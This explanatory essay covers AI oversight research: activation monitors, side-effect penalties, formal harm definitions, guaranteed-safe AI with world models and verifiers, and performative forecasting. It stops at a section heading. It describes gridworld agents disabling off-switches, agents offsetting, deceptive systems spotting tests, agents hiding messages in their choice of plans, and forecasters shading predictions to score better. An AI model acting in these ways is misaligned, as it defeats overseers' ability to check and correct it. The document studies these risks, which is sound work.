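Other tools read the activations without writing sentences about them. The *Jacobian lens* picks out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. It uses averaged Jacobians, which are tables of how small changes in some of a network's values affect others. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve it by sorting activations into clusters, fitting a separate table to each one, and mostly discarding the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, the new version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier lenses, though they call the work preliminary. A lens produces a list of concepts, which leaves less room for invented detail but may not show how the concepts are related. For example, "folder", "copy" and "missing" could describe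 either a deletion that loses data or one that the agent has decided to avoid.

Two large research teams have moved towards practical tools like these. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has proved tractable, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

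For now, an alarming description is more useful than a reassuring one. If a monitor's output suggests that the disk agent expects to lose data, someone can pause the deletion and look for another copy, and a false alarm takes only the time needed to check. If the description doesn't mention loss, the agent may have made the same mistake as its overseers, or the verbaliser may have omitted the agent's prediction of loss.

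## Deciding which predicted consequences count as harm

Suppose the disk agent reports everything it expects to happen if it deletes the backup folder. The disk will have more free space, the folder will be gone, a nightly job will fail and a log will gain a line. Even with a perfect forecast, an overseer needs a *safety specification*, a precise statement of which effects on the world are acceptable, to decide which of these changes matter. The overseer also needs a *baseline*, a course of events to compare with the action's effects. If the nightly job was going to fail anyway, the deletion didn't cause the failure.

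*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed the choice of baseline as a challenge in limiting an agent's side effects. In much of the early work, researchers looked for a general penalty on side effects so that designers would not have to list every forbidden one.

### Three baselines and a vase

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

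r(s, a) − β × d(new state; baseline state)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the new state deviates from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty is large enough that an agent crossing a room will walk around a vase rather than break it to save time, but small enough that the agent will still break the eggs it needs to make an omelette.

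The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. Comparing against it penalises the agent even for changes it didn't cause. In one simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

Another option is to compare the world with what it would be like if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent doesn't interfere. Suppose, though, that the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

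*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that avoids both problems. This baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that step on, given everything the agent has already done. Once the vase is off the belt, the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it there.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt hasn't broken anything yet, and by the time the vase falls, the fall is part of the baseline. The remedy is to compare two rollouts in which the agent stays passive, one starting after the action and the other as if the agent had skipped it. Measuring a side effect therefore requires a world model that can predict what happens both when the agent acts and when it doesn't.

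### Measuring lost options

The distance d could simply measure how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But that measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of access to every possible state x:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states. In a deterministic world, R(s; x) is γᴺ if the shortest route from s to x takes N steps, and 0 if there is no route. The discount γ makes distant states count as less reachable.

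A version of the disk problem with four states shows how this works. The agent can compress the folder and decompress it again. It can delete the folder in either form, but can't restore it. After a deletion, other files can fill the disk and the agent can clear them. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| Current state | Folder intact, disk full | Folder compressed, space free | Folder deleted, space free | Folder deleted, disk full |
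|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doing nothing | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| After compressing | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| After deleting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Compared with doing nothing, compressing reduces only the first figure, by 0.1, so its penalty is 0.1/4 = 0.025. Deleting reduces the first two figures by 1 and 0.9, so its penalty is 1.9/4 = 0.475. Suppose deletion earns a task reward of 1 and compression earns 0.9 because it is slower. The agent will then compress the folder if β is between about 0.22 and 36. It will delete the folder if β is lower and do nothing if β is higher.

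If a second copy exists elsewhere, the agent can restore the folder in one step, and the penalty for deletion drops to 0.0475. The expected penalty therefore depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that a copy exists. An agent that knows 5% of folders have no other copy expects a penalty of 0.069 for an unchecked deletion, while one that uses the 0.1% figure from the administrators' logs expects 0.048. The penalty also counts all states equally, so it is no higher for losing payroll records than for losing old screenshots. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

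*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, considers goals instead of states. Designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The idea is that breaking expensive equipment interferes with many goals, probably including whatever the designers really wanted. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent facing shutdown could preserve its abilities by disabling its off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also deter the agent from making desirable changes.

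### Gridworlds, SafeLife and after

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. The agent had to complete a task without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Penalty and baseline | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
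|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, doing nothing from this step on | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, penalising only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, never having acted | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

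Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's advantage over relative reachability to its baseline and its penalty on gains, and expect relative reachability to pass every test if it uses both. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments show that a penalty with a poor baseline can cause the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0. With the vase, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while the discounted form of relative reachability with the never-acted baseline scored 0.

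The planning agents in these experiments had perfect models of what would happen if they did nothing, and exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced harder tests in large, changing environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells evolve by simple rules. It warned that both penalties needed more research before anyone could use them at that scale. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks, using a single randomly generated auxiliary reward. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

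Designers still had to choose λ by trial and error. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original method offers no principled way to meet a safety target and no guarantee on how often violations occur. It replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ during use with conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for controlling error rates. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone must still define which outcomes are undesirable, and the guarantee doesn't prevent a single irreversible failure, such as destroying the only copy of a company's records.

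### Two definitions of harm

A side-effect penalty measures change, whether or not anyone is worse off. Laws and professional codes usually refer to harm, often without defining it. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) count more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action ā. If the agent takes action a in context x and the outcome is y, the harm is

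h = Σ P(y* would have followed ā | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where U is the person's utility and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced.

The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. An interventional prediction gives a 20% chance of death for both treatments. But treatment 1 kills no one who would have survived untreated, while treatment 2 does. If the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have survived untreated, these deaths amount to 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all patients.

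A world model that predicts only P(outcome | do(action)) therefore can't measure this kind of harm. Trial data can't measure it either. Treatment 2 harms nobody if every allergic patient would have died of the disease anyway, and harms 20% of patients if they would all have recovered, but survival rates would be the same in both cases. Richens and colleagues get the 10% figure by assuming a complete causal model of how each patient responds.

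"Counterfactual harm" proves that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the default. For the disk agent's unchecked deletion, with doing nothing as the default, that is 0.95 − 4.95 = −4. An agent can avoid harm more strongly by giving the harm term extra weight. In a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, a slightly lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, an objective based only on actions, contexts and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains in the changed environment. Such objectives include reward models learned from human feedback.

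Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if choosing it over some alternative caused them to get that outcome instead of a better one. Their test for causation allows other facts to be held fixed when considering the alternative. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died even without the bombing, but the rebels did not actually attack. If we hold that fact fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the bombing harmed them.

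Richens and colleagues object that the same test can count people as causing harm when they did none. In their example, an officer doesn't swim out to save a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier if the officer had tried to save him. If we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as harm. Under the counterfactual definition, the decision does no harm because the soldier would have died either way.

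The definitions also disagree about treatment 1. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which extends Beckers and colleagues' approach, measures harm against the utility of the best available alternative, capped at the default utility. If the customary tip is 20% but the most a customer can give is 5%, a 1% tip causes a harm of 0.04. By this standard, treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die but would have survived with treatment 2 (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8). Its counterfactual harm is zero when the default is no treatment. Richens and colleagues say that zero matches how medicine usually measures a drug's harms, though the stricter standard might suit a doctor who could see in advance how each patient would respond.

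The counterfactual definition is not enough on its own for cases like the drone. Richens and colleagues handle them by ignoring the action's effect on what other agents do, but someone must decide when to ignore it. In one of their examples, a thief steals $1 from a man and thereby prevents another thief from taking $2. In another, a bystander shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two examples have the same causal model, yet many people would say that only the thief did harm. A formula based only on the causal model and the utilities cannot match both judgments.

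### Doing nothing as the standard in 2026

Recent proposals for safe AI still rely on the do-nothing comparison. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis for a programme at the British research funder ARIA, Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a do-nothing counterfactual.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make a similar comparison in LawZero's design for a guardrail, a component that can block a system's outputs. For a harmful event H, the guardrail calculates

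logit P(H | do(release)) − logit P(H | do(abstain))

where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds. It withholds the output if the difference reaches a threshold α. Abstaining normally means giving no prediction. When the guardrail is checking an agent's action, it means falling back on a cautious default.

Log-odds measure relative changes. Doubling the odds of harm adds 0.69 to the log-odds, whether the probability rises from one in a million to two in a million or from 30% to 46%. The scale is therefore sensitive to small increases in the probability of very rare disasters, but a large increase in the probability of a common harm can add no more to the log-odds than one of these small increases.

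The guardrail compares releasing each output with withholding only that output, much like the baseline of doing nothing from this step on. Risk can therefore build up over steps that each look acceptable. If ten outputs each doubled the odds of harm and their effects compounded, the odds would rise 1,024-fold. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues also set a limit for the whole deployment, comparing the deployment with a system that always abstains. They acknowledge that keeping every output below α does not guarantee that the deployment stays within this limit.

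### When doing nothing is harmful

Doing nothing is a poor baseline when it would lead to disaster. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing at any point, the car would crash, so the agent isn't penalized for damage that the crash would also have caused, such as spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that their thresholds need separate analysis where abstaining is risky.

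The disk agent could face the same problem. Suppose leaving the disk full has a 20% chance of crashing a database and losing data. Deleting without checking prevents the crash but still has the usual 5% risk of losing data. If the agent first searches for a second copy and leaves the disk full when it finds none, the risk is about 1.1% (0.1% from false reports and 4.9% × 20% from crashes). The unchecked deletion cuts the odds of data loss almost fivefold compared with doing nothing, so a guardrail with that baseline would allow it, even though it raises the odds almost fivefold compared with searching first.

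The right default often depends on what someone is obliged to do. Richens and colleagues contrast a person who decides not to give a friend some golf clubs with a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for. Both do nothing, but only the clerk does harm, because handing over the clubs is the clerk's default. A doctor who ignores guidelines and leaves a patient untreated may do harm where a passing stranger would not. For the disk agent, the company's rule that administrators search before deleting could serve as the default, since a careful employee would follow it.

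### Who sets the threshold

The choice of default can settle a dispute about whether someone was harmed. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall, but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what would have happened if a person had read the scan, since a person would probably have found the tumour. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, and consider it a strength that their definition makes the disagreement explicit.

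Bengio and colleagues leave human designers to define the harmful event and set the acceptable risk. They say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. The definition in their proposal can be imperfect, they argue, because it is used only in the guardrail and in analysing the system, never as a training goal. But an agent that searches for plans the guardrail will allow could still find one that causes a harm the definition omits.

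Designers may not be the right people to choose an acceptable risk for everyone affected. The manager who wants the disk agent to free up space might accept a 1% chance of data loss, but the employees whose records are in the folder might not. ARIA's programme includes research on how groups with different interests could deliberate over specifications and use bargaining methods to combine their preferences.

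If overseers let an agent decide what counts as harm, they can't check its judgment just by watching what it does. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't determine from behaviour alone how much harm an AI system believes its decisions cause.

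## Explicit world models and proofs of safety

If overseers can't learn what an agent expects or counts as harm by watching it, they can write down their own model of the world and their own standard of harm, then check the agent against both. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes doing this mathematically, using a world model, a safety specification and a *verifier*, which determines whether the agent meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

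They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a very capable system, because testers may miss failures and a deceptive system may recognise that it is being tested. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

### What the definition requires

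Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that meets three conditions:

- The specification expresses how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative assurance that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the right answer with enough computation.
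- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it overestimates them.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A verifier needs a world model to check whether the company's records survive, rather than just which commands the agent issues. A proof cannot cover an effect that the model leaves out, so engineers aim for a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows everything that could really happen and perhaps some things that couldn't.

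In the formal version, π is the agent's policy and m is the world model:

m(s, a) = a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation

ψ(π, m) = a number between 0 and 1

V(π, m) = the verifier's result for ψ(π, m), which may be a range

For the disk agent, ψ could be the probability of losing data. The agent qualifies if V lies within a permitted range, such as 0 to 1%.

Nobody has to trust the agent or understand how it works. An untrusted AI system can search for the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code written by people. They also expect that in many domains a world model will be easier to inspect than a policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well.

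### Risk and ignorance

The world model returns a set of distributions because it has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. People can assign a probability to each possibility under *Bayesian* uncertainty, but they have no sound basis for choosing those probabilities under *Knightian* uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight.

Suppose engineers have two theories about the company's backup folders, one in which 1% hold the only copy of their contents and another in which 9% do. If the engineers consider the theories equally likely, they can average them and use 5%. If they can't say how likely either theory is, the model keeps both, and the verifier has to assume 9% when it calculates the greatest possible risk.

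Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list the actions a person might take, without assigning probabilities, and that the proof hold for all of them. For example, the company's model might include the possibility that a colleague moves files into the backup folder on any night. Such a model can stay simple enough to read, whereas one that predicted people accurately would itself amount to a general AI system.

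### A bound on the risk from three states

A small calculation shows how the parts work together. Suppose the disk agent cleans up every night, and the company cares about one set of records, which exists in two copies, one copy or none. The engineers don't know the exact chance of moving from one state to another overnight, but they agree on a range for each:

| Tonight | Two copies tomorrow | One copy tomorrow | No copies tomorrow |
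|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 95–98% | 2–5% | 0% |
| One copy | 70–90% | 8–25% | 2–5% |
| No copies | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The specification requires that, starting from two copies, the chance of having none within four nights is at most 1%.

The verifier works backwards. Let uₖ(s) be the highest possible chance of losing the records within k nights, starting from state s. Then

uₖ₊₁(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s) × uₖ(s′)

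where the maximum is over all probabilities that lie within the ranges and add up to 1. With two copies, the worst case is a 5% chance of dropping to one. With one copy, it is a 5% chance of losing the records, a 25% chance of still having one copy and a 70% chance of recovering to two. This gives

uₖ₊₁(two) = 0.95 uₖ(two) + 0.05 uₖ(one)

uₖ₊₁(one) = 0.70 uₖ(two) + 0.25 uₖ(one) + 0.05

Both values are zero for k = 0, and the bounds then grow as follows:

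| Nights | Highest risk from two copies | Highest risk from one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 0.55% | 6.74% |
| 4 | 0.86% | 7.07% |
| 5 | 1.17% | 7.37% |

The agent meets the specification for four nights, but the verifier could not certify a fifth. The bound holds even if the probabilities change from night to night, as long as they stay within their ranges. With the most favourable probabilities, the four-night risk would be 0.12%, so if the model is right, the true risk is between 0.12% and 0.86%.

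Suppose the engineers find that the last copy is more fragile than they thought, and widen the range for the probability of losing it from 2–5% to 2–10%. The four-night bound rises to 1.66% and the agent fails, although the agent has not changed. If the true probability were 10% and nobody had updated the model, the proof of the 0.86% bound would still be mathematically correct, but the real risk could be almost twice as high.

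Omitting an effect from a model can do more damage than getting a number wrong. In this model, the two copies never disappear on the same night. If a synchronisation tool had a 0.5% chance each night of deleting both, the risk over four nights could reach 2.75%.

Overestimating the risk also makes the bound less useful. If the engineers knew nothing about what happens to a single copy, the model would have to allow for a 100% chance of losing it the next night. The bound would then be 14.3%, which is correct but of little use to a company judging whether its agent is safe.

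Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the risk that the model itself is wrong. If that probability is at most ε per step over n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1%, this is 99.6% over four steps but 37% over 1,000. For the disk agent, adding the 0.4% chance of a model error to the original bound of 0.86% gives 1.26%, which exceeds the 1% limit. Engineers have to estimate ε from evidence about the world, because no proof can establish its value.

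### How strong the model and the guarantee can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if someone built it successfully:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and code |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from science |
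| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The table of copies would be at level 3 if experts had audited its ranges. A learned simulator such as Genie 4 would be at level 1, no matter how realistic its worlds look. One system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

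Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that language models write *probabilistic programs*, which describe uncertain processes in code that experts can read and correct. Another option is to learn a distribution over theories from data, an approach that Bengio has developed further.

They rank verifiers from 0 to 10. The lower levels consist of increasingly systematic tests, including *fuzzing*, in which a tool keeps changing the inputs to provoke a failure. At level 6, the tests would cover every input if they ran forever. At level 8, the tester also knows how much remains uncovered after a limited time. Level 9 provides a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to check. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee.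 The disk calculation reaches level 10, since a person can check it in a few minutes.

Specifications can be ranked on a similar scale, from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. For example, a flawless proof about a black-box simulator wouldn't show whether the simulator is accurate.

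### Can a model cover the physical world?

Critics of the framework argue that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from. Even with complete rules, someone would have to measure the starting state of whatever the agent might affect. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life was close to the limit of what researchers could do. A full simulation of how a new virus affects a human body would have to model trillions of more complicated cells, possibly over years of simulated time.

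The critics also point to the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the code was free of certain internal faults, but their proof did not cover the landing. A faulty transistor or an unexpected gust could still have destroyed the rover.

Defenders reply that a guarantee needs only a sound model, which requires much less than a complete one. They suggest that researchers could check every protein a virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair would let it enter. This would show that the virus can't infect people without the need to simulate a body, though it would also rule out some useful gene therapies. In an even simpler approach that avoids the biology, a safety board lists the DNA sequences that a synthesis machine may produce, and engineers prove that the machine will make nothing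 else.

That last proof is far more feasible, but only because the board now makes the difficult prediction. The protein check still relies on the scientific claim that a virus has no other way in. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, writing that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation.

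In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework has only moved the problem "around a bit", since its advocates must now show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds still supports proofs as one part of a wider set of safety measures, and maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs against general properties and has around a million users.

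Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The disk example supports them, because an outsider who reads the table can ask why the copies never disappear together, and the answer might reveal the synchronisation tool. But a threat model in ordinary language could prompt the same question. The mathematics adds a way to see how much each answer matters, as with the rise from 0.86% to 2.75%.

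They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This seems right about the AI system's own model, but that model may be implicit and impossible for people to read. The framework requires a model that people can inspect and trust, and extracting one from a capable system is the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

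Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a small language model has far too many weights for formal tools to reason about. This is a weaker objection to the framework, which can treat the agent as a black box and check the plans it proposes. The agent could still exploit its freedom to choose among acceptable plans, perhaps to pass on a hidden message. Some advocates also suggest requiring a proof that the plan is the only valid one, so the agent can only give that plan or decline to answer. However, few practical tasks have just one acceptable solution.

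The two sides disagree less about where proofs are useful. Defenders accept that the approach suits domains with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Critics object that advocates use these closed domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but use the dangers of general AI to show that guarantees are necessary. If a general agent can write to people, its most serious effects may well depend on how those people respond. A model could allow for every possible response, but the bound might then be as uninformative as the 14.3% in the disk example.

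### Watching for errors in the model

A safety guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong. If an observation contradicts the model, a trustworthy backup system would take over and bring the system to a safe state. Switching the AI off is not always safe, for example when it is controlling a moving car.

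They would also limit how long each guarantee must last. The disk agent could run for four nights and then stop unless the verifier approved another period. The new calculation would start from the actual number of copies, so the company would not have to assume that both had survived. An existing engineering design shortens the horizon further. The verifier checks only that the main controller keeps the system in a state from which a simpler backup controller can recover. This check may require looking only two steps ahead.

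A proof of safety depends on assumptions, and monitoring the system is a reasonable way to check them, although some critics think that a plan to monitor shows that the developers don't believe in their own guarantee. It is harder to know whether the warning will come in time. If the records drop to one copy much more often than the model allows, a monitor can notice while one copy remains, but if the model is wrong about how often the last copy disappears, the first sign may be that the records are gone.

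### ARIA changes course

The main funded attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, ARIA's £59 million programme. It set out to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs in a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. David Dalrymple, a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the programme's founding director, and Ammann now directs it. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop methods for providing quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA (2025) also planned to give one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning the system would need.

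ARIA cancelled that grant later in 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A special team now seemed much less valuable because general-purpose models would probably soon be able to do the work.

In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports moving the £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Another aim of the original plan was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and has turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second phase of work on physical systems, though existing projects could finish. ARIA had wanted to show that people could use AI through a gatekeeper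 with much less risk than through a general-purpose chatbot. That plan relied on the assumption that companies might not release high-risk AI openly, which ARIA says has proved false.

These reasons concern timing and politics, so the change of course is not evidence that a gatekeeper can't work. But ARIA cancelled the phase that would have tested the most disputed claim, that engineers can give useful guarantees about AI systems acting in the physical world. The programme still funds some of the groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on mathematical languages for different kinds of uncertainty, which people could use to build sound overapproximations. Ammann's thesis also still includes energy, transport and medical devices as later targets.

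Software is an easier place to start, because a program runs on a machine whose rules people wrote down when they designed it. Critics of the wider framework mostly accept that proofs work for software. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

### What people and AI systems have proved so far

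For decades, the main obstacle to verifying software was the amount of work it took. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. Verification did produce real security. Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme that built verified flight-control software for vehicles including a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

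AI has greatly reduced the work needed to write such proofs. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, in which general-purpose models had to write code and prove that it met each specification. Their success rates in the three proof languages tested were 27%, 44% and 82%. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

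The largest result came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines, or almost 1.5 million per library on average. No person could read them all, so confidence in the result depends on the program that checks the proofs and on whether the properties are the right ones. Ammann warns that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, which remain hard to get right for a real system.

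None of these results came from a gatekeeper, and none covers an agent's effects outside a computer. Ammann's programme is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including one on containing AI agents, but has not yet announced a finished proof from them. The zlib proof is already useful for the disk agent because it shows that compressing the backup folder with that library would not damage the files.

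## Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

Experts can list by hand everything that might happen to one set of records over four nights, but nobody could do this for a general agent. Some researchers therefore want to train a predictor on large amounts of data and ask it what each action would cause. Such a predictor is an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. It seems safer than an agent because it takes no other actions. But people act on its answers, so if training rewards it for being right, it may learn to give answers that come true because of how people respond to them.

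### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecasts a run with probability p, the chance of a run becomes

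f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts makes itself true. Oesterheld and colleagues treat such *fixed points* as the standard of honesty, because the forecast matches the real chance once people have reacted to it. Now suppose the AI receives the logarithmic score, where closer to zero is better:

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run after the forecast | Expected score |
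|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.25 |

The best forecast by this measure is about 97%. It is slightly dishonest, and it makes a run almost certain at a bank that would probably have survived a forecast of 10%. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% also score equally well, although they have very different results for the bank's customers.

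The logarithmic score normally rewards honesty because the true chance q stays fixed while the forecaster chooses p. If the chance is f(p) instead, the derivative of the expected score has an extra term:

f(p)/p − (1 − f(p))/(1 − p) + f′(p) ln[p/(1 − p)]

When the forecast is honest, the first two terms cancel. The third is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome or the forecast is exactly 50%. At 90% the third term is positive, so the forecaster gains by raising the forecast, and at 10% it is negative, so the forecaster gains by lowering it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

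Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, provided there is a limit on how strongly forecasts influence events. They also prove that no scoring rule can do this for questions with more than two possible answers.

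Checking the forecasts against events may not expose the problem. A newspaper AI that always predicted 90% in such cases would be perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape its data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

### Does fitting past data remove the incentive?

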